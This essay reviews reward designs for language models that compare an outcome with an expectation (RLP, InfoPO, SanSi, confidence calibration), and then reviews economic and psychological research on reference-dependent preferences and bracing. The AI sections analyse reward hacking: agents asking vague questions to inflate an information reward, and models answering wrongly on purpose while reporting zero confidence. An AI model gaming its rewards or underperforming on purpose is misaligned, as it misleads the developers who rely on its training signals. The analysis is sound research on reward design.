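But in the algorithm as published, the copy has no effect on training. For each point in the text, the model writes several thoughts, and the program uses their average reward as the baseline, as GRPO does. The copy's prediction is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels exactly when the baseline is subtracted.

For example, suppose two thoughts give the next word log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.8.

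| Copy's log-probability | Rewards | Average reward | Reward minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 and −0.4 |
| −5 | 4.0 and 3.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 and −0.4 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 and −1.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 and −0.4 |

The model can't gain by making the copy worse, whether the copy is frozen, slow or fully up to date. In the last row, both thoughts make the prediction worse than no thought, yet the update still reinforces the less harmful one. The copy would matter if the program set negative rewards to zero, as ΔBelief-RL does, or if it compared thoughts from different parts of the text.

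The lag therefore can't explain RLP's good results. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the method to a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same text. After all versions received the same further training, the RLP version still scored higher than the ordinarily trained one, 42.5 to 39.9.

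Auzina and colleagues' comparison in 20 Questions comes closest to testing the lag, because one of the alternatives to clipping was a slow reference copy modelled on RLP. Like the raw changes, the slow copy made training less stable because it produced large and often negative rewards. The comparison doesn't show whether a lagging copy prevents gaming.

### How much an answer changes the next action

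ΔBelief-RL and RLP both need a known answer, either the secret word or the next word of a document. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not. It trains agents to help users whose requests are incomplete, such as a request to book a flight that gives no date, and rewards a question if the user's reply changes what the agent does next. After a conversation, a program computes the log-probability of the agent's next action twice, once with the user's reply in place and once with "No information found." in its place. The reward is the difference, averaged over the words of the action.

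Kong and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this reward equals, on average, the information that the reply carries about the next action. The information doesn't have to be useful, so the noisy television problem can recur when an agent chooses to copy noise. For example, the agent could ask the user to pick a number from one to eight and then repeat the user's answer. If all eight numbers are equally likely, the reply carries 3 bits about the agent's next message but doesn't help with the booking.

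The proof compares the agent's action with its average behaviour over all the replies it might have received, but the program compares the action with the agent's behaviour after the placeholder, which gives the agent another way to inflate its reward. Suppose the agent looks up the customer's order 90% of the time, whatever the reply. If it does the same after the placeholder, the reward for looking up the order is correctly zero. If it does so only 10% of the time after the placeholder, the reward is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, although the reply made no difference. The agent would have lowered its reference point without changing how it treats users.

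The updates don't directly train the agent to react oddly to the usual placeholder, because they reinforce only what it wrote after real replies. Kong and colleagues also tested four placeholders, including random words, and the average difference in behaviour was between 0.19 and 0.22 for all of them. If the agent had learned an odd reaction to the usual placeholder, its result should have stood out from the others, but it didn't.

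Kong and colleagues looked for a simpler exploit, in which the agent asks vague questions because long replies change its next action a lot. They compared targeted questions, such as a request for an order number, with generic ones, such as "Could you tell me more?", both with and without a gate. The gate reduces the weight of the information reward when attempts at the same task differ in success, since the agent can then learn from the outcomes.

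| | With the gate | Without the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top 10% of turns by reward | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

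Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones and conversations became longer. For responses of similar length, targeted questions earned 0.32 more than generic ones with the gate and 0.06 less without it. The information reward used the same formula in both cases, so the difference comes from what the agents had learned to ask and how they reacted to the replies. This is the clearest evidence in this group of methods that training on such a reward can lead a model to exploit it. The timing of the gate may not fully explain the result, because the gate never exceeds one half and removing it may also have made the information reward larger overall.

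Two other results show why the information reward needs to be combined with a task reward. Performance was stable when the information reward's weight was between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell markedly at 2. When Kong and colleagues removed the task reward, the 4-billion-parameter agent's average score fell from 0.481 to 0.319, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326.

### Subtracting the stated probability

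In the methods so far, the model can earn a reward by being more confident after a step than before it. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, compare the model's confidence with the outcome itself. SanSi is a language model adapted to choose among listed options. It writes no text and returns a probability for each option. Gan and colleagues mostly trained it directly on the correct answers, but in one experiment they switched to reinforcement learning after the first 200 of 1,000 steps. The program drew 32 answers for each question according to the model's own probabilities and gave each answer a the reward

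r(a) = d(a) − p(a)

Here d(a) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(a) is the probability the model assigned to it. A lower p(a) increases the reward for a right answer and reduces the penalty for a wrong one.

Gan and colleagues subtract the probability because a reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, however uncertain the answer is. Their reward is a number through which no gradient passes, so the average update is

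Σ p(a) [d(a) − p(a)] ∇log p(a) = Σ [d(a) − p(a)] ∇p(a) = −∇ ½ Σ [p(a) − d(a)]²

The sum on the right is the Brier score, the total squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcome. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. When an answer is certain, training therefore pushes its probability to 1. If 70% of human annotators chose an option, its d is 0.7 and training pushes its probability towards 0.7. The program also subtracts the group mean, which only rescales the update.

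The baseline here is the model's own probability, which depends on the action. The resulting bias is intended because it makes the model report its uncertainty.

An agent that maximised the expected reward itself would behave differently. The following is a calculation from the formula, not something that Gan and colleagues observed. Suppose there are two options and the agent knows which is right. If it gives the right option probability p, its expected reward is

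p(1 − p) − (1 − p)² = 3p − 2p² − 1

This is highest at p = 0.75, where it equals 0.125. At p = 1 it is zero.

| Probability of the right answer | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Effect of the update, reward held constant | Slope of the expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | raises p | +1 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.125 | raises p | 0 |
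| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.08 | raises p | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | none | −1 |

Changing p changes both how often the agent picks each answer and how much reward each answer earns. The update counts only the first effect, since the program holds the reward constant. An agent that counted both would stay unsure of an answer it knew, so that being right would still surprise it and earn more reward. It would give up some correct answers for this, but only until the extra reward from surprise no longer made up for the loss.

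With more options, the agent would hedge further. The best probabilities lie halfway between the truth and an even split over the K options, which gives a known right answer

p = (K + 1)/(2K)

This is 0.625 for four options and approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows. It is never above 0.75.

Gan and colleagues' results fit the calculation for a reward held constant. The model gave its correct answers an average probability of 0.85, above the highest value that a reward maximiser would ever state. Overall, it was still overconfident by about 7 percentage points. It answered 71.7% of the 10,027 test questions correctly, about the same as the 72.0% from direct training, and its calibration error was lower (0.076 compared with 0.093). It was somewhat worse at recognising questions whose key evidence was missing.

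The expected reward is still a poor measure of progress. As a model learns a two-option question, its average reward rises from 0 to 0.125 and then falls back to 0. A developer who saved several versions during training and kept the one with the highest average reward would therefore choose a model that hedges. This selection would favour a low reference point, even though no gradient does.

Gan and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence. With two options, dividing would make the update no longer depend on the size of the gap between probability and outcome.

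### Confidence as part of the answer

The protection in SanSi also depends on the model having no separate way to state its confidence. The probability in the reward is the one the program uses to draw the answer, so the model can't understate it without answering correctly less often. A chatbot that writes an answer followed by "confidence: 80%" chooses the answer and the confidence separately. If its reward were correctness minus stated confidence c, an answer with a chance p of being right would earn p − c on average, so the best policy would be to write 0% every time. Holding the reward constant wouldn't help, because the stated confidence is one of the model's actions, and training reinforces whichever actions earn more.

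Using the Brier score for written confidence removes the reason to understate it, but creates another problem. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study rewards that depend on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right. They point out that a model can sometimes earn more by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence, which they call confidence reward hacking. The table compares this strategy with an honest attempt at a question that the model has a 40% chance of getting right.

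| Reward | Honest answer, confidence 40% | Deliberately wrong answer, confidence near 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score only: −(1 − c)² if right, −c² if wrong | −0.24 | 0 |
| Brier score, plus 1 if right | +0.16 | 0 |
| Twice the Brier score, plus 1 if right | −0.08 | 0 |

In the first and third rows, the model gets a higher reward for failing on purpose than for trying. It makes the outcome worse to match a low expectation, rather than lowering its expectation to make a good outcome look better.

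Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid this. Honest confidence must give the highest expected reward, and that reward must never fall as the chance of being right rises. More confidence must also never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. A reward that combines 1 for a right answer with a Brier score meets these conditions as long as the Brier score's weight is no more than 1. In their experiments with question-answering and mathematics datasets, rewards that broke the conditions could lead models to game some of the questions, while models trained with rewards that met the conditions resisted doing so.

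## Consumers whose utility depends on what they expected

People also judge outcomes against their expectations. An employee paid $50,000 is likely to feel it as a loss if she expected $60,000, but would be pleased if she expected $40,000. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) builds this comparison into the standard economic theory of consumer choice. In the model, the lower a consumer's expectations, the happier any given outcome makes her. But she can only expect what she believes will happen, which limits how much she can gain by expecting little.

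### An unexpected gift

Utility in the model has two parts. Consumption utility, m, is the value of having something, whatever the person expected. Gain-loss utility compares the outcome c with a reference point r, which is what the person recently believed she would get:

u = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

In the simplest version, μ multiplies a gain by η and a loss by ηλ. The weight η determines how much gains and losses matter compared with consumption itself, and λ measures loss aversion. The examples in this section use η = 1 and λ = 3, so a loss hurts three times as much as an equal gain pleases.

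Suppose a gift is worth 100 to someone. If it comes as a surprise, she gets 100 from having it and another 100 from the gain. If she fully expected it, she gets only the first 100. If she was unsure, she compares the outcome with each possibility and weights each comparison by how likely she thought that possibility was.

| What she expected | Utility if the gift arrives | Utility if it doesn't |
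| --- | --- | --- |
| No gift | 200 | 0 |
| An even chance of the gift | 150 | −150 |
| The gift for certain | 100 | −300 |

In both columns, utility rises as the expectation falls, and Kőszegi and Rabin prove that this holds for any outcome. A person who could choose her expectations freely would therefore expect nothing, whether or not the gift was coming.

A person with accurate expectations does much worse. If the gift has an even chance of arriving and she knows it, her utility averages zero, the same as if nobody had mentioned a gift. With a one-in-four chance, her utility averages −12.5, so she would be better off with no chance.

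### Expectations that the consumer will confirm

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that expectations are rational, so the consumer correctly predicts the prices she will face and how she will respond to them. They call a plan a personal equilibrium if a consumer who expects to follow it prefers to follow it. She can't escape this requirement by lowering her expectations at the last moment, because the reference point takes time to adjust. In their example, someone who has long expected to receive $100 learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get it. She changes her belief at once, but she still feels the missing money as a loss when the time comes.

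A consumer knows in advance the price of a pair of shoes worth 100. She judges shoes and money separately, each against what she expected, so an unexpected purchase is both a gain of shoes and a loss of money.

| Price | Expected to buy, buys | Expected to buy, doesn't | Didn't expect to buy, buys | Didn't expect to buy, doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | −280 | 120 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | −220 | −120 | 0 |
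| 150 | −50 | −150 | −400 | 0 |
| 220 | −120 | −80 | −680 | 0 |

At a price of 80, a consumer who expected to buy gets 100 − 80 = 20 from buying. If she walks away, she gains 80 in money but loses 300 for the shoes she was counting on, for a total of −220. If she had not expected to buy, buying would give her the same 20, plus 100 for gaining the shoes and minus 240 for losing the money, for a total of −120.

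The first row shows why a consumer might want to expect little. At a price of 20, her utility would be 120 if she bought after expecting not to, but only 80 if she bought as expected. But she knows that she would buy at that price whatever she had expected, so she can't sincerely expect not to. The only personal equilibrium is to expect to buy and then do so.

Both plans are self-consistent at every price from 50 to 200, including 80 and 150. A consumer who expects to buy the shoes buys them to avoid losing them, and one who expects not to buy keeps her money to avoid losing it. The limits are the value of the shoes multiplied by (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ), which is one half here, and by its inverse, 2. The consumer therefore still has some choice about what to expect.

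Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the consumer picks the self-consistent plan with the highest utility, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. If she knows the price and follows her plan, she experiences no gains or losses, so buying the shoes is worth 100 minus the price and not buying is worth 0. She therefore plans to buy at 80 but not at 150. They prove that when nothing is uncertain, the preferred equilibrium is the choice with the highest consumption utility. Choosing among expectations can keep her from paying 150 for shoes worth 100, but it can't give her a gain relative to what she expected.

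### Uncertain prices

Gains and losses return when the consumer is uncertain, because some outcomes will be better than others she thought possible. Suppose she thinks the shoes will be free with probability q and far too expensive otherwise, then finds them at a price in between that she had hardly considered. The most she will pay is 50 + 50q, which is 50 if she had no hope of getting them, 75 if she thought she had an even chance and 100 if she was certain. Kőszegi and Rabin call this increase the attachment effect.

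A second effect, the comparison effect, depends on the price she expected. If she was certain she would buy at a price p no higher than 50, the most she will pay is 100 + p/2. She would pay up to 120 if she had expected to pay 40, but only 100 if she had expected to get the shoes for free, because any price then feels like a larger loss.

A seller can therefore profit by shifting the buyer's reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of car dealers who promise a very low price and try to raise it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. The attachment effect helps the dealer, but the comparison effect can make this backfire if the final price seems too high compared with the promised one.

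Rational expectations can leave the consumer worse off even without a manipulative seller. Suppose the shoes cost either 0 or 50 with equal probability. The only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices, which gives an average consumption utility of 75. Gains and losses from the uncertain price subtract 25, leaving 50. Each further point of loss aversion subtracts another 12.5, so with λ above 7 she would be better off if the shop were closed. She can't avoid this by planning never to buy, because she knows she would take the shoes if they were free, and expecting that chance of getting them makes her attached enough to pay 50 as well.

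Committing early can solve this kind of problem. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) distinguishes choices made at the last moment from commitments made long enough before the outcome to become the reference point. One of its examples is insurance against a 50% chance of paying $100. With a premium of $70, the possibilities are as follows.

| What she expected | What she does | Average utility |
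| --- | --- | --- |
| To insure | Insures | −70 |
| To insure | Takes the risk | −60 |
| To take the risk | Takes the risk | −100 |
| To take the risk | Insures | −160 |

A person who expects to pay $70 for insurance would do better to cancel at the last moment, because paying nothing would then feel like a gain of $70. She foresees this, so she can't expect to insure, and she ends up with −100. If she could sign a binding contract early, she would get −70, so being able to exploit a low reference point leaves her 30 worse off.

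### News about future consumption

In the 2006 model, people feel gains and losses only when an outcome arrives. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009) added gains and losses from news. If a person's beliefs about her future consumption improve or worsen, she feels part of the gain or loss immediately. This immediate part has a weight w between 0 and 1, which may be larger for news about the near future.

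She measures the change by comparing her old and new beliefs rank by rank, the worst outcomes with the worst and the best with the best. If an even chance of 0 or 100 becomes a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 100, she feels one tenth of the loss she would feel from losing 100.

Suppose she has an even chance of a prize worth 100, and w = 1. Learning the result raises or lowers her expectation by 50. The gain counts as 50 and the loss as 150, so the news lowers her utility by 50 on average, even though it doesn't change the average prize. Now suppose she first receives a hint that is right 75% of the time. The hint moves her expectation up or down by 25, which lowers her utility by 25 on average. The final result then lowers it by another 37.5 on average, for a total of 62.5. Some of the additional reduction comes from cases where the hint raises her expectation and the result then lowers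 it.

A little algebra shows where the cost comes from. Adding up every gain and loss along the way gives

η × (final expectation − first expectation) − η(λ − 1) × (sum of all falls)

If her beliefs are accurate, the first part averages zero because good and bad news balance out. The second part depends on how much her expectation falls along the way, including falls that are later reversed. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that λ is above 1, so falls lower her average utility. The same calculation for other values of λ gives the following averages.

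| Weight of a loss relative to a gain, λ | Result all at once | Hint first, then result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −50 | −62.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +12.5 | +15.6 |
| 0 | +25 | +31.3 |

At λ = 1, losses count as much as gains, so only the first and last expectations matter and splitting up the news makes no difference. If λ is below 1, losses count for less than gains, so every fluctuation raises a person's utility on average, and she would want her news in as many contradictory pieces as possible. In the extreme case, λ = 0, losses don't count at all, and her utility from news has the same form as the clipped confidence reward for language models.

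Kőszegi and Rabin prove that a loss-averse person is always better off receiving two pieces of news together, as long as neither arrives later than it would have. They also point out that their model implausibly implies that utility falls without limit as news arrives in ever smaller and more numerous pieces, each felt in full, yet many investors check their shares every day. They attribute this implication mainly to the simplifying assumption that the reference point catches up completely between any two pieces of news, however close together. With λ below 1, the same assumption would make utility rise without limit.

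Experiments on betting provide indirect support. In a 1997 study by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters that Kőszegi and Rabin discuss, people bet much less when they learned the result of every round than when they learned only the combined result of three rounds. Those who saw every result could also change their bets more often, but a later experiment tested the two differences separately and found that the frequency of feedback explained most of the effect.

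### Trying to surprise oneself

When news about the future weighs less than present outcomes, one way a person can manage her feelings is to learn bad news early, when it hurts less. With w = 0.5, she feels a loss of 25 instead of 50 if she finds out about the prize in advance. This reduction is real and requires no false belief.

She can also try to surprise herself by spending more today than she planned. Suppose she has 90 to spend over two periods and plans to spend 45 in each. If she moves a small amount x (in utility) from the second period to the first, she immediately gains x but loses 3wx from the worse outlook. She gains by breaking her plan if w is below 1/3, or below 1/λ in general.

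But she foresees this too. With w = 0.2 and logarithmic consumption utility, the best plan she will keep is to spend 50 now and 40 later. Because she expects to spend the 50, it brings no surprise, and the uneven spending lowers her utility. If w is at least 1/3, the loss from cutting future spending is enough to keep her to the even plan.

Uncertainty weakens that protection. If she doesn't learn how much money she has until just before she spends it, and the amount varies enough, she overspends at every level of wealth as long as w is below 1. She already knew she might spend less in the second period, so planning to do so feels less like a loss.

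The same threshold would apply if a person could talk herself out of an expectation, which the model doesn't allow. Suppose she is certain of a gift worth 100. Convincing herself that it won't come lowers her utility by 300w now and raises it by 100 when the gift arrives, so she comes out ahead only if w is below 1/3. If she gives news about the future more weight than that, lowering her expectation hurts more than the later surprise pleases. Someone who never had the high expectation doesn't suffer this initial loss.

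The loss people feel when they change their expectations also affects which equilibrium they reach. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Web Appendix for “Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans”* drops the assumption that people start with sensible expectations. Suppose a consumer already expects to buy the shoes at 150. Switching to the better plan of not buying would raise her later utility by 50, but giving up the shoes in her mind lowers her utility now by (300 − 150)w. If w is above 1/3, she keeps her plan to buy. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people reliably reach the preferred equilibrium only if they learn about a choice early enough that changing plans doesn't lower their utility, and have no reason to switch again later.

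### Working towards an expected income

Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 paper also applies the model to taxi drivers, who choose how long to work each day. Some earlier studies found that drivers stopped sooner on days when they earned more, as if they had a fixed income target. In the model, the target is the income the driver expected that morning.

Suppose a driver values the effort of an afternoon's driving at 90, and she had expected an even chance of an afternoon good enough to keep working. If her morning earnings match her expectations, she continues for any afternoon income above 90. If they are 30 lower than expected, she continues for anything above 80, because working reduces the loss. A fully expected pay rise doesn't change the threshold, because it raises her target and earnings equally.

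The theory is hard to test on real drivers because researchers can't see what the drivers expected. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2011), Abeler, Falk and colleagues therefore controlled expectations in a laboratory. Participants counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits for up to an hour, and could stop at any time. Each correct table added 20 cents to their earnings. Before starting, they chose one of two sealed envelopes. One would pay them what they had earned, and the other a fixed amount, €3 for one group of 60 people and €7 for another.

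Under standard theory, the fixed payment shouldn't affect how long someone works, because it doesn't change how much they earn for completing another table. But a loss-averse participant can reduce the possible disappointment by stopping when their earnings are close to the fixed payment, so that both envelopes contain similar amounts.

| Fixed payment | Average earnings when stopping | Stopped at exactly €3 | Stopped at exactly €7 |
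| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €3 | €7.37 | 15.0% | 3.3% |
| €7 | €9.22 | 1.7% | 16.7% |

The fixed payment was the most common stopping point in both groups. To test whether participants were just stopping at a number they kept seeing, Abeler and colleagues ran two further versions of the €3 experiment. In one, they added €5 to both envelopes, which removed the number 3 from the instructions, but stopping at €3 in earnings was still the way to avoid a loss. There, 13.3% stopped at €3. The other version kept the number on display but paid the €3 as a possible bonus on top of the earnings, so stopping at €3 no longer prevented a loss. Only 3.3% stopped there. Participants who were more loss averse in a separate set of gambles also stopped closer to the fixed payment.

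The effect must be weaker for many people than in this section's examples. Each table was worth 10 cents on average, since the participant had an even chance of being paid for it. With η = 1 and λ = 3, gains and losses would raise this value to 20 cents while earnings were below the fixed payment and reduce it to zero once they were above it. Nobody would then work past that point, but most participants with a fixed payment of €3 did.

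The experiment shows that people work to avoid falling short of an expectation someone else has given them. Participants had little opportunity to lower the expectation instead, because the experimenters chose the fixed payment and told everyone the odds.

### Mugs, pens and mixed results

Other tests concern the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch gave each person either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and let them swap it for the other. At least eight people kept their item for every one who swapped. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the owners expected to keep what they had, so trading it away felt like a loss. If they are right, changing what owners expect should change the effect.

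Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people an item and varied the probability that they would be allowed to trade it. Those with a lower chance of trading were more likely to keep the item when they did get the choice. According to Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, an earlier version of the study gave mugs to 45 participants and used a coin flip to set their chance of being able to trade for a pen. With a 10% chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 44% with a 90% chance. The result reversed among 63 others who couldn't see that the assignment was random, with 38% keeping the mug at a 10% chance and 71% at a 90% chance. This second group may have taken a low chance of trading as a hint about what the mug was worth.

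Heffetz and List removed ownership altogether. Each of 102 participants saw a mug and a pen, and flipped a coin that assigned them one of the two. Participants in one group had a 99% chance of receiving the assigned item and a 1% chance of choosing for themselves, while the other group had the reverse odds. Everyone took a quiz to check that they understood the odds, then stated which item they would choose.

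With η = 1 and λ = 3, the model predicts that someone who is almost certain of getting the mug will choose the pen only if it is worth more than twice as much to her. Participants tended to choose the item that the coin had assigned, but those with a 99% chance of receiving it were no more likely to do so than those with a 1% chance. In a second experiment with 434 people, the differences were small and often opposite to the prediction. Heffetz and List (2014) concluded that expectations without ownership didn't reproduce any of the endowment effect.

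This is a more direct test than Ericson and Fuster's, and has far more participants. Expectations may still matter once people own something, which is how Heffetz and List suggest reconciling the two results. A few minutes with a set of printed odds may also be too short to form a reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin's model doesn't specify how recent the relevant expectations must be, which makes it harder to refute.

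*Randomizing Endowments* (2014) tested the theory by telling owners that they might be forced to exchange their item for another. If the two items are equally valuable and the chance of a forced exchange is above one half, the owner mostly expects to end up with the other item. Keeping her own would then feel like the larger loss, so she should choose to trade. The experiments, with 930 people in total, found only "some tentative support" for the theory.

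*Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* describes the tests, including a 2017 study by Gneezy and colleagues, as having mixed results overall. It notes that early experiments on exchange and effort tended to support Kőszegi and Rabin's predictions. Differences between people could explain some of the disagreement. For someone with λ below 1, the prediction about forced exchange reverses, because she enjoys gaining a new item more than she minds losing the old one. An experiment that averages over people with λ above and below 1 could therefore find little or no effect even if expectations influenced everyone in it.

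## People who choose their own beliefs

If Kőszegi and Rabin's consumer could believe whatever she liked, she would expect the worst and be pleasantly surprised by everything else. Gollier and Muermann (2009) point out in *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment* that David Bell's 1985 theory of disappointment has the same implication. Bell's theory doesn't account for how unpleasant it is to wait while expecting the worst. Two economic models do account for this and let people hold inaccurate beliefs. In one, people become optimists, and in the other they may become either optimists or pessimists.

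### Optimism as the best belief

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people enjoy good prospects before they arrive. A person acts on her beliefs, and her beliefs are the ones that give her the highest average happiness over time. With one decision now and one outcome later, they maximise

½ × (expected utility according to her beliefs) + ½ × (expected utility according to the true probabilities)

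The first half is her happiness while she waits, and the second is her average happiness when the outcome arrives. The true probabilities appear in the second half because they determine what she actually gets.

Suppose she has $100 and can bet any part of it, at even odds, on an event with a true probability of 60%. Her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth, scaled so that not betting is worth 0.

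| Believed probability | Amount she bets | Utility while waiting | Average utility of the result | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% (true) | $20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 61% | $22 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 82% | $64 | 22.2 | −11.2 | 5.5 |
| 95% | $90 | 49.5 | −53.6 | −2.1 |

Raising her belief from 60% to 61% adds 0.43 to her utility while she waits and lowers the average result by only 0.02. The loss is small because $20 is the best bet, and bets close to the best one are almost as good. Brunnermeier and Parker show that a little optimism is generally worthwhile for this reason. Larger errors lower the average result more, and the best belief here is about 82%. At that belief she bets so much that she would do better on average by not betting, but the pleasure of anticipation more than makes up for the loss.

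This model has no disappointment, so the outcome feels the same whatever a person expected, and she gains nothing by lowering her expectation. A higher expectation makes her happier while she waits, so she becomes an optimist. An agent that maximises prediction error instead benefits from a low estimate, because the error is the outcome minus that estimate.

Some people in the model look like pessimists. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, an asset pays 1.2 with a probability of 75% and 0.4 otherwise. At a price of 0.986, 78% of investors believe the probability of the high payment is 82% and buy the asset. The other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against the asset. Both groups are wrong about the probability, and both are optimistic about their own bets.

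### Trading anticipation against disappointment

Gollier and Muermann add disappointment. In one version of their model, a person picks the expectation y that maximises

k × u(y − ηy) + E[u(x − ηy)]

Here x is the outcome, and E is the average over the true probabilities. The first term is the pleasure of anticipation, weighted by k. The second is how the outcome feels when it arrives, after subtracting a fraction η (between 0 and 1) of what the person expected. With η = 0.5, a person who expected $100 and gets $100 feels as if she had received $50.

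Expecting one more dollar raises the amount she savours by 1 − η and lowers how every outcome feels by η. Gollier and Muermann prove that the best expectation is below the average outcome if the outcome is uncertain and

k ≤ η/(1 − η)

They also assume that marginal utility is convex, meaning that an extra dollar matters much more to someone who feels poor. With η = 0.5, the condition is that anticipation counts no more than the result.

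Suppose an employee will receive a bonus of either $100 or $200, with equal probability. Let u be the logarithm and η = 0.5. In the model, her expectation y is the certain amount she would find as good as the gamble, given her beliefs. If her beliefs were accurate, y would be $133, below the average of $150, because she dislikes risk. An expectation below the average therefore does not always mean that she is pessimistic, so the table also gives the probability she would have to assign to the larger bonus.

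| Weight on anticipation, k | Best expectation | Believed probability of the larger bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $100 | 0% |
| 1 | $122 | 35% |
| 2 | $154 | 72% |
| 4 | $176 | 89% |

She is a pessimist if k is below 1.25 and an optimist if it is above. Gollier and Muermann suggest that k is larger when the wait is longer, because she has more time to enjoy her hopes. People should then be optimistic about distant results and pessimistic about imminent ones. Unlike Kőszegi and Rabin's model of news, this model doesn't count the pain of lowering an expectation during the wait.

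The two models also make different predictions about risk. Brunnermeier and Parker's optimist bets more because she acts on her inflated beliefs. Gollier and Muermann's optimist chooses her gamble using the true probabilities and forms her beliefs afterwards. She usually bets less than someone who feels neither anticipation nor disappointment, because a high expectation makes a bad result feel worse. Gollier and Muermann cite a survey in which more optimistic people were also more averse to risk. They add that many households own no shares, which is hard to explain if everyone is an optimist who takes extra risks.

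### What limits self-deception

| Model | Why not expect the best? | Why not expect the worst? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell's theory of disappointment | Disappointment | No reason |
| Brunnermeier and Parker | Bad decisions | Lost anticipation and bad decisions |
| Gollier and Muermann | Disappointment | Lost anticipation |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | Beliefs must be accurate | Beliefs must be accurate |

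In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a person has reason to limit her optimism only when it could lead her to a bad decision. If she can do nothing about an outcome, she believes that the best possible one is certain. Gollier and Muermann point out that people may therefore be happier with fewer options, which give them fewer ways to act on a false belief.

Both models also limit which beliefs are possible. Brunnermeier and Parker let people misjudge probabilities but not believe in impossible events, so someone without a lottery ticket can't expect to win. Gollier and Muermann keep the expectation between the lowest and highest possible outcomes. In the first row of the bonus example, this limit stops the employee from lowering her expectation to $85. When a person chooses between investments, Gollier and Muermann fix the range of allowed expectations in advance. Jouini, Karehnke and Napp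 (2014), in *On portfolio choice with savoring and disappointment*, instead derive the range from the gamble and reach different conclusions about investment.

In the model in *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2008), optimists think an event more likely if they stand to gain from it, and pessimists think it less likely. People in this model don't weigh pros and cons.

### Forecasts that fall before the news

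People tend to lower their forecasts as a result approaches, which psychologists call bracing. *Forsaking Optimism* (Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, 2006) reviews a study in which Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez (1996) asked students four times to forecast their score on an exam. Several weeks before the exam, the forecasts were higher than the students' actual scores. They were more realistic after the exam, and again shortly before the results. As the professor handed back the papers, they fell below the actual scores.

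The first drop may be ordinary learning, since students who have sat an exam know more about how it went. New information could also explain why final-year students in the same research lowered their forecasts of their starting salaries as graduation approached, which made the forecasts more accurate. According to the University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996), only those looking for a job became more pessimistic. But the last drop in the exam forecasts came without any new information about the exam and made the forecasts less accurate.

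Carroll and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers told some students that 25% of students would soon receive a $78 bill because of an error. Students who needed money gave higher estimates of their own chance of getting a bill than better-off students did. When the researchers described a refund instead, both groups gave estimates of around 25%, which suggests that the students who needed money braced for a loss without lowering their hopes of a gain.

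Bracing may not be a deliberate attempt to avoid disappointment. In *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*, Shepperd, Grace and colleagues (2005) tested whether students take their own nerves as evidence that they did badly. They gave 108 students a 40-question verbal test and a cup of decaffeinated coffee, and analysed forecasts from 101 of them. Some students expected their results in three days, while others had a sealed envelope that supposedly contained their score. The experimenters told half of each group that the coffee was strong and might make them feel anxious.

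| What students heard about the coffee | Results in three days | Results in the envelope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decaffeinated | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| Strong | +2.5 | +2.4 |

The numbers show how far the average forecast was above or below the actual score. Expecting results soon removed students' optimism only when they had no other explanation for feeling nervous. In a separate survey, 96 students explained why they had lowered a forecast as a professor returned an exam. The most common reasons were avoiding disappointment (37%) and anxiety or insecurity about the score (26%).

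Other people lower their expectations before a task to make themselves work harder, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. Though capable, they predict failure and use the resulting anxiety to prepare. They haven't gamed their reference point if the preparation also improves the outcome.

Time reported on a study that fits this pattern. Students who expected their marks soonest scored around the 60th percentile on average, while those who expected them latest scored around the 40th and were more likely to forecast very high marks. Students outside the study averaged the 50th. But the prospect of quick feedback may have raised marks and lowered forecasts separately, so the study doesn't show that pessimism improved anyone's work.

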